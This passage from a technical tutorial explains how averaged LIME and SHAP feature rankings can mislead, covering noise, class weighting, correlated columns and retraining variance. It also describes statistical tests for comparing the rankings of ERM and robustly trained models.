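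In tabular data, every patient has a value for every feature, so the square root changes the spacing of the scores but not their order. The number of occurrences still matters if LIME drops features, and by default the software keeps only ten per explanation. Suppose a feature appears in ten of 50 explanations, with a coefficient of 0.10 each time. Its average is 0.02 if the analyst counts the missing coefficients as zero and 0.10 if the analyst leaves them out. Comparing two models requires using the same rule for both, and keeping all the features avoids the problem.

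None of these formulas uses the true outcomes, so a feature can have a large averaged coefficient and still make predictions worse, like the ward code in the model that used it backwards. Loss-based importance does use the true outcomes, as in the earlier test that scrambled a feature and measured the increase in error. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) mentions two other global methods. LOCO retrains the model without the feature, and SAGE divides the model's predictive performance among the features by the same game-theory rule as SHAP.

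### The heart-failure ranking

The table shows the five highest LIME averages from Li's study of heart-failure risk, next to approximate SHAP averages for the same logistic regression. The SHAP values are in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a predicted probability $p$.

| Feature | Mean absolute LIME coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction | 0.2917 | 2.3 |
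| Diabetes | 0.1931 | 1.2 |
| Age | 0.1324 | 1.1 |
| Anemia | 0.1242 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Hypertension | 0.0988 | 1.0 |

If LIME ran with its usual settings, the first number means that copies in the patient's ejection-fraction bin had a predicted risk about 29 percentage points higher or lower, on average, than copies outside it. The average doesn't show which of the two had the higher risk. It also doesn't mean that ejection fraction accounts for 29% of the risk, or that improving a patient's ejection fraction would lower the risk by 29 points. The ratio of 2.2 between ejection fraction and age applies only to this model, these bins and the probability scale.

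Diabetes is easier to interpret because it has only two values. Li's explanation of a single patient lists the condition "−0.63 < Diabetes ≤ 1.58", which shows that LIME received diabetes as a standardized number and put the two values in separate bins. Each coefficient therefore compares copies with diabetes to copies without it, and the difference averages about 19 percentage points.

LIME and SHAP disagree about fourth place, which Li attributes to their different theoretical foundations. Part of the explanation is probably simpler. If a condition adds $a$ to the output of a linear model, LIME's coefficient is $+a$ or $-a$ for every patient, so the average absolute value is $|a|$. SHAP measures from the average patient. If a share $p$ of patients has the condition, its value is $(1-p)a$ for them and $-pa$ for the others, and the average absolute value is

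$$2p(1-p)\,|a|$$

In Li's data, 25.1% of patients have anemia and 44.8% have hypertension, so the factor is 0.38 for anemia and 0.49 for hypertension. If the two conditions had equal SHAP scores, anemia's LIME score would be about a third higher than hypertension's.

Li also divides each method's scores by that method's largest score and reports that the results differ by less than 0.10 for the top five features. Ejection fraction has the largest score under both methods, so it gets 1.0 from each. Hypertension gets about 0.50 from SHAP but only 0.34 (0.0988/0.2917) from the other method, a difference of about 0.16.

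The ranks below second place also depend on which 50 patients Li drew. As in the running example, the coefficient of a numerical feature like age is about four times as large in the outer quartiles as in the inner ones, so an average of 0.1324 corresponds to roughly 0.21 for the youngest and oldest patients and 0.05 for the rest. With four fewer patients from the outer quartiles in the sample, age would have averaged about 0.12 and fallen below anemia. Random draws of 50 patients often differ by that much. Li reports no margin of error for the averages.

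### Noise does not cancel

Suppose the model ignores a feature, and the feature's LIME coefficient varies around zero from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05. Positive and negative errors are equally likely, but the absolute value makes them all positive. For normally distributed noise, their average is

$$0.05\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.040$$

The useless feature therefore outranks one with a steady true coefficient of 0.03. Explaining predictions for 5,000 patients instead of 50 only brings the useless feature's score closer to 0.040.

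This happens only when one feature is noisier than the other, which is common. For example, a yes/no feature that is positive in 1% of the reference data has about five times as much noise as one that is evenly split. If both features had a standard deviation of 0.05, the one with the true effect would rank first, but its score would be 0.047 against 0.040 for the other.

Running LIME 25 times for each patient and averaging the coefficients before taking absolute values cuts the standard deviation to 0.01 and the useless feature's score to 0.008. Taking absolute values first and then averaging gives a score of 0.040 again.

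Another method takes less computation because it needs only two independent runs per patient. The analyst multiplies the two coefficients and averages the products over all patients. The errors in the two runs are unrelated, so their product averages zero. The result is close to 0 for the useless feature and close to $0.03^2=0.0009$ for the other one. Its square root is a root-mean-square score on the original scale, which gives more weight to large effects than the averaged absolute coefficient does.

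Noise can also look like a difference between two models. If robust training halves the spread of the model's outputs, it roughly halves LIME's sampling noise too. The useless feature's score then falls from 0.040 to 0.020, and an analyst might report that robust training halved the model's reliance on a feature that neither model uses.

Irrelevant features also receive credit in experiments. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) used synthetic datasets in which only one of two features mattered and found that LIME overestimated the importance of the other. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) points out that noisy scores for a word like "the" can add up to a high global score even if the word is irrelevant to the model.

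Repeated runs do not help if the model itself has fitted noise in the training data. According to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), tree-based importance measures favor features with many distinct values, and global SHAP scores can have a similar bias. One correction it describes shrinks the SHAP values from the training data according to how well they agree with values from other data. This helps find features that carry real information about the outcome. For comparing two models, the uncorrected score may be more relevant, because a model that has fitted noise in a feature still relies on that feature.

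### Effects in small groups

A feature with a LIME coefficient of 0.4 for 10% of patients and zero for everyone else averages 0.04. A second feature with a coefficient of 0.05 for every patient ranks above it, although the first feature's coefficient is eight times as large for the patients it affects. If a robust objective lowered the 0.4 to 0.1, the first feature's average would fall by only 0.03, and it would still rank below the second.

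Reporting the average separately for each group solves this if each group has enough explained patients. A random sample of 50 contains about five patients from a 10% group and has a 36% chance of including no one from a 2% group. Drawing a fixed number of patients from each group is better. For effects that depend on group membership, LIME also needs reference data from that group, as in the dialysis example.

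LIME and SHAP averages can differ greatly for a rare feature. Suppose 1% of patients have a condition that adds 0.4 to a linear model's output. The average absolute LIME coefficient is 0.4, because LIME compares even patients without the condition with copies that have it. The average absolute SHAP value is only 0.008. Both numbers are correct, but the LIME average measures the size of the effect, while the SHAP average also depends on how many patients have the condition.

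If the analyst doesn't know which groups to look at, other summaries can help. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compared four of them on SHAP values:

- the mean absolute value
- the range, from the lowest value to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of cases in which the feature is among the top three

One model used US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was in the top three for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range because a few people had extreme values.

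The range can depend on a single patient with a recording error. The typical range avoids this but can miss a small group completely. For example, if a feature raises the risk for only 2% of patients, all of its nonzero values lie above the 95th percentile.

All ten machine-learning developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. Seven of them later saw all four rankings for the same model. They became less certain about what the model had learned, and several treated disagreements between the rankings as places to start debugging. They also worried about the extra time this would take.

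### Probabilities and log-odds

Weighting one class more heavily can change every LIME coefficient without changing how the model uses its features. In a well-specified logistic regression with plenty of data, giving the patients who deteriorate $c$ times the weight multiplies their odds in the training data by $c$. The fitted probability changes from $p$ to $p'$, where

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log c$$

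Only the intercept changes, by $\log c$. With $c=19$, a patient's predicted risk rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The feature coefficients $w_j$ stay the same, but the slope of the probability with respect to feature $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j}=w_j\,p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.0475 to 0.25, so each feature's local effect on the probability becomes 5.3 times as large. For a patient whose risk rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the effects shrink by the same factor.

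This may account for much of the fifteenfold difference between the two LIME coefficients for age in the earlier lung cancer example. If the patient's predicted risk was 50% under balanced training and 1.7% otherwise, the change in scale alone would make the slopes differ by that much.

In a model without interactions, the common factor scales all of a patient's slopes equally, so the ranking by average absolute slope stays the same. With interactions, the ranking can reverse. Suppose 90% of patients have a predicted risk of 0.05 and 10% have a risk of 0.5. Feature A has a log-odds coefficient of 0.5 in the low-risk patients and 0 in the high-risk patients. Feature B has a coefficient of 1 in the high-risk patients and 0 in the low-risk patients. The table shows the averages before and after the analyst sets $c=19$.

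| Score | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute slope of the probability | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.113 | 0.005 |
| Average absolute slope of the log-odds | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

On the probability scale, B ranks first before the change and A ranks first after it, although the model uses both features in exactly the same way. The weights moved the low-risk patients to the steep part of the probability curve and the high-risk patients to a flat part.

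Default LIME compares averages over whole bins, so the effect of the intercept is less regular. For a patient with a baseline risk of 0.05, two yes/no features that add 1 and 3 to the log-odds raise the probability by 0.075 and 0.464, a ratio of about 6. At a baseline of 0.5, they raise it by 0.231 and 0.453, a ratio of about 2.

Explaining the log-odds instead of the probability removes the effect of an intercept shift. With LIME, the analyst can do this by treating the log-odds as the output of a regression model. This works less well for a random forest, which can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 and so give infinite log-odds. The analyst then has to cap the probabilities, and the choice of cap affects the explanation. Moving it from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the largest possible log-odds.

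If the ranking on the log-odds scale still changes, the intercept cannot be the only cause. The class weights may have changed the coefficients too, which can happen when the model is misspecified or the sample is small.

Another option is to report each feature's share of the total:

$$S_j=\frac{I_j}{\sum_k I_k}$$

A feature's share of the total absolute score stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by the same factor. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used shares to test where explanations go wrong. It added random features to several datasets and measured the original features' share of the total absolute SHAP value. Random features received a substantially larger share in cases where the model was uncertain because it had too little relevant data.

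Because shares must add up to 100%, a feature's share can change even when its score doesn't. If three features score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first falls to 0.1, the second feature's share rises from 30% to 50%. In the logistic version of the running example, removing the shortcut left the laboratory value's coefficient at 2, but its share rose to 100% because the ward code's score fell to zero. Shares are therefore best reported with the scores.

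### Correlated columns and categories

Duplicate columns can reverse an averaged LIME ranking, as they did with permutation importance. In the running example, the ERM model's averaged LIME coefficients are 1.18 for the ward code and 0.43 for the laboratory value. If three identical ward columns split the 1.18 evenly, each scores 0.39, and the laboratory value ranks first.

Other models put all the weight on one of two nearly identical columns. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) describes an experiment with LightGBM in which feature B was a copy of feature A with a little noise added. SHAP credited A and gave B no importance. When the researchers changed the column order, SHAP credited B and gave A no importance. If the ordinary and robust models had their columns in different orders, an analyst could mistake this switch for an effect of the training objective.

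Categorical features cause a similar problem. Many models need one-hot coding, which replaces a category with a yes/no column for each possible value. Suppose a hospital has four equally common wards, which add 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 to a linear model's output. The analyst can keep all four columns or drop one as the reference category. If one is dropped, the other coefficients measure differences from that ward. This choice changes the scores without changing the prediction for any real patient.

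| Coding | Largest LIME score of any ward column | Sum of the LIME scores | SHAP values added up before taking absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four columns | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First ward as reference | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Second ward as reference | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

LIME treats the columns as separate features, so one of its copies can be on two wards at once or on none. Adding up the absolute scores counts the same ward difference more than once. It is better to give LIME the ward as a single categorical feature and convert it into columns only when passing the copies to the model. The averaged coefficient is then 0.27 under any of the three codings.

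With SHAP, the analyst can add up the signed values of the ward columns for each patient, then take the absolute value. In this example, the result is 0.2 whichever ward is the reference. The same method works for groups of correlated features, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, which have a correlation of 0.83 in Li's data. It gives a score for blood pressure as a whole but cannot show which of the two measurements the model uses.

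### Discarding features with low scores

A score near zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a model can use a feature even when its SHAP value is exactly zero for every possible patient. They constructed a model with two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The output clearly changes with the first feature around the ring, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point.

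This is possible because the usual version of SHAP replaces features independently of each other, so it runs the model on combinations that lie off the ring. The outputs there can cancel the effects on the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the off-ring outputs to produce this cancellation, so their example shows that it can happen, not how often it does.

They also proved that the conclusion becomes safe if the analyst computes SHAP values for these artificial combinations as well. If the values are zero for all of them, the model doesn't depend on the feature. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently and then runs SHAP on the shuffled table. For a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, suppose the resulting average absolute SHAP value is at most $\epsilon$. Then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

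$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]<d^2\epsilon$$

where the average is over shuffled patients. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the most common way to approximate SHAP values, with an extra term for sampling error.

The bound is too loose for most rankings. With 15 features and an average score of 0.01, it allows a mean squared difference of 2.25, but two outputs between 0 and 1 cannot have a squared difference above 1. The score would have to be under 0.00005 to guarantee a typical difference below 0.1. The result justifies dropping features with scores extremely close to zero, but not dropping every feature in the bottom half of a bar chart.

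LIME can miss a feature that works only in combination with another, even though it draws features independently. Suppose a model outputs +1 when two yes/no features agree and −1 when they differ. Flipping either feature changes the output by 2 for every patient. If both features are split evenly between yes and no and the table has 15 features, default LIME gives each of the two a coefficient of less than 0.1, because the positive and negative effects nearly cancel over the copies. SHAP gives each an absolute value of 0.5.

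*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* tested LIME on data of this kind and found that it gave the two features comparable importance. But the scores were normalized to add up to 1, which would hide that both were small.

### From the model to the data

Even a perfect description of the model may not describe the disease. Li concludes from the ranking that clinicians should focus on monitoring and improving ejection fraction and on managing diabetes. The ranking adds little support for this advice, though the advice may be good. The dataset's documentation does not explain how its creators labeled patients as high or low risk. Li acknowledges "outcome circularity" and describes the model as reproducing guideline-based scoring. If the labels came from a formula that uses ejection fraction, a high rank for ejection fraction mainly shows that the model learned the formula.

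Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe such a case openly in *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes*. They calculated a risk label for each of 320 young athletes from a weighted combination of the input features, without following the athletes to see who was injured. Because SHAP and LIME tend to agree on a logistic regression anyway, they repeated the analysis on a neural network. That makes the check on the explanations stronger, but the ranking still describes a label that the researchers defined themselves.

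Business researchers often read explanations as facts about the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, for example about what makes customers leave. The share was 16.1% among papers in leading journals.

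Wang and colleagues tested how often such conclusions would be right by simulating 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, with known formulas for the outcome. They trained many kinds of model on each dataset, picked the most accurate and compared its feature ranking with the ranking from explaining the true formula. Agreement was high on average, but for some datasets the rank correlation for SHAP fell to about 0.5.

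This is a lenient test of LIME, because Wang and colleagues also used LIME to rank the features of the true formula. If LIME underrates a feature in both the model and the formula, the two rankings still agree.

High accuracy did not guarantee a correct ranking. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues ranked features by mean absolute SHAP value for ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other. In one dataset with 20 features, one feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. Correlation between features was the data property most strongly associated with wrong rankings. Averaging LIME explanations over several random seeds helped only modestly because it removes the explainer's noise but not the differences between similarly accurate models.

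Disagreement between those models' explanations was the most useful warning sign. Rankings that agreed more with each other tended to match the true formula better, with correlations of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost uninformative, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.02. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and testing them by other methods.

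## When two rankings differ by more than chance

Retraining a model with a different random seed usually changes its feature ranking somewhat, even with the same objective. A difference between the rankings of an ERM model and a robustly trained one is evidence about the objective only if it is larger than the differences that retraining alone produces. To check this, an analyst needs a measure of the distance between two rankings and a retraining baseline, which is that distance measured between training runs of the same learner.

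### Measures of agreement

Suppose one model ranks five features in the order A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman correlation starts from $d_j$, the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$. For $p$ features without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2-1)}$$

Four features move by one place, so the sum is 4 and $\rho=1-24/120=0.8$.

Kendall correlation compares pairs of features. The two models order eight of the ten pairs the same way and two pairs (A and B, D and E) the opposite way, which gives $(8-2)/10=0.6$. Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, but a value of 0.8 doesn't mean the same amount of agreement in each.

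Top-$k$ Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both top-$k$ lists divided by the number in either list, regardless of order. In the example, both top-three lists contain A, B and C, so their overlap is 1. The top-four lists share three of the five features they contain between them, so their overlap is 0.6.

With $k=5$, the overlap between two lists can only be 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 or 1, for zero to five shared features. The overlap expected by chance depends on how many features the table has. Two random top-five lists have an average overlap of 0.06 if there are 47 features and 0.28 if there are 12.

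In a wide table, Spearman correlation mostly reflects features that hardly matter. The table shows two changes to a ranking of 47 features.

| Change to the ranking | Spearman correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Features 1–5 trade places with features 6–10 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Features 1–5 stay in place, and the other 42 fall in random order | 0.29 on average | 1 |

A robust objective could replace all five leading features and leave the correlation at 0.99. But if most features have scores near zero, noise alone can lower the correlation a lot while the top of the ranking stays the same. Kendall correlation has the same weakness, and would be 0.95 if all five leading features were replaced.

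### Many good models, many explanations

The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He used the term to mean that a class of functions often contains many different models with about the same minimum error rate (*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025). The duplicate ward columns are a simple case, since a model can use either column and make the same predictions.

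Gene data provide a more realistic example. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees to distinguish two types of leukemia using 7,129 gene measurements from each of only 72 patients. On three splits into training and test data, the model classified the test patients perfectly, but the three genes with the highest SHAP scores differed between splits.

An analyst who trains many good models can therefore choose, deliberately or not, which explanation to publish. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) measures this risk by finding the feature that the largest number of near-optimal models place in their top $k$, then computing the share of models that leave it out. If that feature is in the top three of 15 out of 20 models, the share is 25%. According to *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), the choice of optimizer and penalty can change which genes a model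 selects without a matching change in its performance. Robust training often uses a stronger penalty than ERM, so the penalty may explain part of a difference in rankings.

Even with a single model, explanation methods can conflict on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) call this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often met such conflicts. Twenty-four thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

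Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. For a neural network that used seven features to predict reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Agreement was much higher for one image classifier, where LIME and SHAP scored the same image regions and had an average rank correlation of 0.90. In 86% of responses to a later survey question about such disagreements, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do.

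Using the same explanation method for the ERM and robust models prevents disagreement between methods from affecting the comparison, but the conclusion may still hold only for that method.

### The retraining baseline

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that correlated features limit how stable a ranking can be. Suppose two features, A and B, are interchangeable, so that one training run yields a model that relies more on A and another yields an equally good model that relies more on B. A ranking that is faithful to each model puts A first for one and B first for the other, but a stable ranking gives the same order for both. No ranking can be both faithful and stable unless it leaves the two features tied.

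Two correlated features can get very different scores even though their order is random. In boosted trees, each new tree is fitted to what the earlier trees left unexplained, so the feature that the first tree happens to use stays ahead. Under simplifying assumptions about how trees split, Caraker and colleagues show that the leading feature's score is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is here the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.8, the leading feature scores 2.8 times as much, and training with another seed could reverse their order.

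Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend training several models, averaging the scores and testing each pair of features. For $M$ models, the test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{|\bar\Delta|}{s/\sqrt M}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference between the two features' scores and $s$ is its standard deviation across models. With 25 models, an average difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.04, $Z$ is 1.25. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the analyst should report a tie.

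How much two rankings differ by chance depends on the learner. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP rankings from different seeds had an average Spearman correlation of 0.990 for a random forest but 0.909 for a neural network. A correlation of 0.93 between the rankings of an ERM model and a robustly trained one would therefore be unusually low for that forest but unremarkable for the network.

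Variation can also come from the explainer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, varied the training seed and the explainer's background sample separately. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on their smaller datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, while the explainer caused more on the two larger ones, with about 45,000 each. On one of the larger datasets, rerunning SHAP on the same neural network changed the top feature in 43% of comparisons between runs, although the scores moved little. These figures are for single predictions, and averaging over many cases removes some of the noise. Procedures such as those in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) can verify that the top of a ranking is not a product of the explainer's sampling noise, but only for one fixed model, so the order could still change after retraining.

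RoSHAP, the method of Xiang and colleagues, builds variation between training runs into the score itself. It draws a random sample of the training cases with replacement, refits the model, and adds up each feature's absolute SHAP values over the cases left out of the sample. After many repetitions, the score of feature $j$ is

$$(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which the feature's total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. One with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores only 24.

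In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, ten of them informative, a ranking based on 1,000 refits placed eight of the ten in the top 12, as did a ranking based on ten refits. In an ordinary SHAP ranking from a single run, the top four features were all informative, but the strongest informative feature scored zero. That zero is hard to explain by sampling alone, because the same feature had a nonzero total in all 1,000 refits. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how unreliable a single run usually is.

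RoSHAP is less suitable for comparing two learners, because it combines size and stability in one number. If a robust objective left a feature's median at 10 but raised its standard deviation from 2 to 4, the score would fall from 50 to 25, and an analyst might report lower reliance. Reporting the median and standard deviation separately avoids this. The refits also vary only the data, and Xiang and colleagues leave randomness in the training procedure to future work.

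### Six learners on freight data

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) measured agreement within and between learners. They used 5,964 records of international shipments of medicines and test kits to predict whether each shipment went by air rather than by truck or ship. Four of the 47 features were numerical (quantity, value, unit price and weight), and the other 43 were yes/no columns for the destination country and product group.

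The six learners were logistic regression, three neural networks of different sizes, a random forest and boosted trees. None of them used a robust objective, so the study shows how to measure disagreement between learners but provides no evidence about robust training. Balfaqih and Arief trained each learner 100 times, with a new train-test split for each repetition that all learners shared. For the first 20 repetitions, they computed SHAP values for 100 test shipments per model and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. The 20 rankings for each learner form 190 pairs.

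| Comparison | Spearman correlation, all 47 features | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, retrained | 0.917 | not reported |
| Random forest and boosted trees, retrained | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.76 and 0.80 |
| Small neural network, retrained | not reported | 0.38 |
| Different learners, rankings averaged over 20 runs | 0.83 to 0.98 | 0.44 on average |

The tree ensembles look less stable than logistic regression by Spearman correlation, but their top-five lists were the most stable of all. Balfaqih and Arief attribute the low correlations to the many features with scores near zero, whose order is mostly noise. Correlations between different learners were high because most features barely mattered in any of them, but the overlap between their top-five lists ranged from 0.11 (one shared feature) to 1 (all five).

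It may seem odd that different learners agreed more than two runs of the same random forest did. The reason is that Balfaqih and Arief averaged each learner's scores over 20 runs before comparing learners, but compared single runs within each learner. For scores with independent noise, if two single runs have a correlation of $r$, two averages of 20 runs have a correlation of

$$\frac{20r}{1+19r}$$

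For $r=0.77$ this gives about 0.985, which is only a rough guide for ranks but a much fairer baseline than 0.77. Logistic regression and boosted trees had the lowest correlation, 0.83, so their rankings probably differ by more than chance. The highest correlation, 0.98, is about what we would expect from comparing a tree ensemble with itself.

Balfaqih and Arief read the differences as an example of the Rashomon effect, but the models were not quite equally accurate. Accuracy was 86.8% for the random forest and 83.3% to 85.0% for the linear and neural models, and the forest's advantage was statistically clear. Logistic regression and the two smaller networks relied mainly on destination and product group, while the largest network and the tree ensembles relied more on the numerical features. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because the simpler models could not make full use of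 quantity, price and weight.

The same study includes a deletion test. Balfaqih and Arief replaced each model's top five features, first with their training averages and then with values drawn at random from the training data. They compared the effect with that of replacing five random features. The table gives averages over the six learners.

| Features replaced | Change in predicted probability, averages | Predictions flipped, averages | Change in predicted probability, random values |
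|---|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% | 19.3 points |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% | 17.9 points |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% | 5.9 points |

The random values are a useful check because averaging a yes/no column gives a fraction that no real shipment has. Balfaqih and Arief conclude that both methods find features the models use, and that the disagreement between learners therefore "reflects real differences between the models."

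The results support the claim about the top features, but the claim about the disagreement doesn't follow from that. Suppose two models use quantity and weight almost equally, with scores of 0.201 and 0.200 in one and 0.200 and 0.201 in the other. Deleting the top features would greatly affect both models, even though the difference in order is trivial. Two runs of the small neural network typically shared only two or three of their top five features, yet both could pass the deletion test. The test is also easy to pass because it compares the top five features with five random ones, which on average include only about 0.5 of the top five.

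Deleting each model's top five features from the other model as well would be more informative. If boosted trees rely on different features from logistic regression, deleting the regression's top five should change their predictions much less than deleting their own top five.

One shipment in the study also illustrates the disagreement problem. For most of the models, SHAP gave the shipment's quantity a positive contribution to the probability of air transport, but LIME gave it a negative coefficient. SHAP compared the quantity with those in a background sample. Balfaqih and Arief ran LIME without bins, so its coefficient estimated a local slope.

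### Five models of hepatitis C

*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) found the opposite pattern, with low correlations but high overlap among the top-ranked features. The study trained five models to sort 615 people into healthy controls and three stages of disease, using 12 features. The table shows how well the models' SHAP rankings agreed.

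| Pair of models | Spearman correlation | Features shared in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest and two kinds of boosted trees, with each other | 0.92 to 0.96 | 5 |
| Logistic regression and a support vector machine | 0.70 | 4 |
| Logistic regression and the tree models | 0.62 to 0.64 | 4 |
| Support vector machine and the tree models | 0.52 to 0.57 | 4 |

The average top-five overlap is 0.77, compared with 0.44 in the freight study. Part of the gap comes from chance, since two top-five lists are more likely to overlap when there are 12 features than when there are 47. Even so, the freight models agree better by Spearman correlation but worse by top-five overlap, so an analyst's conclusion would depend on which measure they used.

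Alalawi kept the models' settings fixed and argues that any difference in rankings must therefore come from the model class. But Alalawi also used an exact SHAP method for the tree models and a sampling approximation for logistic regression and the support vector machine, so the difference between the two groups could partly reflect the explainer. The study also has no retraining baseline. The rankings come from one seed, one data split and 50 test patients, and the repeated runs measured only predictive performance. Only 75 people in the dataset had any stage of the disease, so another split might well have changed the rankings.

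### A permutation test

To test whether a robust objective changes the ranking, an analyst can train both learners $S$ times, giving them the same data split and random seed each time. Several other things have to match:

- Both learners need the same procedure for tuning penalties and choosing when to stop, or the test compares those choices as well. An ERM model with the robust model's penalty is a useful extra control.
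- The analyst should explain the same patients in every run, from a set that no run trains on, and give LIME the same reference data and random copies for both learners.
- The measure of distance, and $k$ if it uses top-$k$ lists, should be fixed before anyone sees the rankings. Trying several measures and reporting the most significant one would produce too many false alarms.

Let $R_s^A$ and $R_s^B$ be the rankings of the two learners in run $s$, and let $D$ be a distance, such as 1 minus the Spearman correlation. The test statistic is the average distance between learners minus the average distance within them:

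$$T=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\left[\sum_{s\ne t}D(R_s^A,R_t^B)-\sum_{s<t}\Big(D(R_s^A,R_t^A)+D(R_s^B,R_t^B)\Big)\right]$$

The first sum leaves out pairs of rankings from the same run. Any two rankings of the same learner come from different runs, so pairs that compare different learners should too.

With Spearman distance, $T$ has a simple interpretation. If $\bar r_j^A$ and $\bar r_j^B$ are the average ranks of feature $j$ over all possible runs on the dataset, the expected value of $T$ is

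$$\frac{6}{p(p^2-1)}\sum_j\big(\bar r_j^A-\bar r_j^B\big)^2$$

Noise that moves ranks up and down from run to run cancels out, and only a difference in the average ranks remains.

If the objective made no difference, swapping the labels "ERM" and "robust" in any run would produce an equally likely result. The analyst therefore repeatedly swaps the labels at random within each run, recomputes $T$, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original value. Each run is an exchangeability block, and *Multi-level block permutation* describes this kind of shuffling within blocks. The analyst doesn't move rankings between runs because an unusual data split can affect both learners in the same run.

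In the running example, suppose ERM puts the ward code first in all six runs and group DRO puts the laboratory value first in all six. Every distance within a learner is 0 and every distance between learners is 2, so $T=2$. Swapping the labels in one run reduces $T$ to 0.67. Of the $2^6=64$ possible arrangements, only the original and its complete reversal reach 2, so the p-value is $2/64=0.03$. With five runs, the smallest possible p-value is $2/32=0.06$, so even perfect separation would miss the usual 5% threshold.

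With 20 runs there are more than a million arrangements, and a random selection is enough. If $b$ of $B$ random arrangements give a $T$ at least as large as the original, the p-value is

$$\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

For instance, 12 out of 999 gives (12 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.013. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level.

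The relevant sample size is the number of training runs. Explaining predictions for 5,000 patients with one ERM model and one robust model gives very precise feature rankings for those two models, but doesn't show how retraining would change the rankings. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) compared the explanations of image classifiers with identical architectures and reported a p-value of essentially zero for every pair of distinct models. Two ERM models trained with different seeds would probably also differ by that standard.

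The baseline also depends on what changes between runs. Logistic regression on a fixed dataset usually gives the same model for every seed, so the data split has to vary. But two random training sets that each contain 80% of the patients share about 80% of their members. Rankings from newly collected patients would usually vary more, and the test can't show whether the difference would persist in those patients.

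### When the test finds no difference

A p-value above 0.05 may mean that the objectives lead to similar rankings or that the analyst trained too few models to detect a difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing to tell these apart. The analyst decides how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the data rule out differences of that size in either direction. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) advises setting these limits in advance. At the 5% level, the analyst checks whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the limits.

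Suppose a change of 0.02 in the ward code's averaged absolute coefficient would matter. The ERM and robust models differ by 0.005 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the number of runs.

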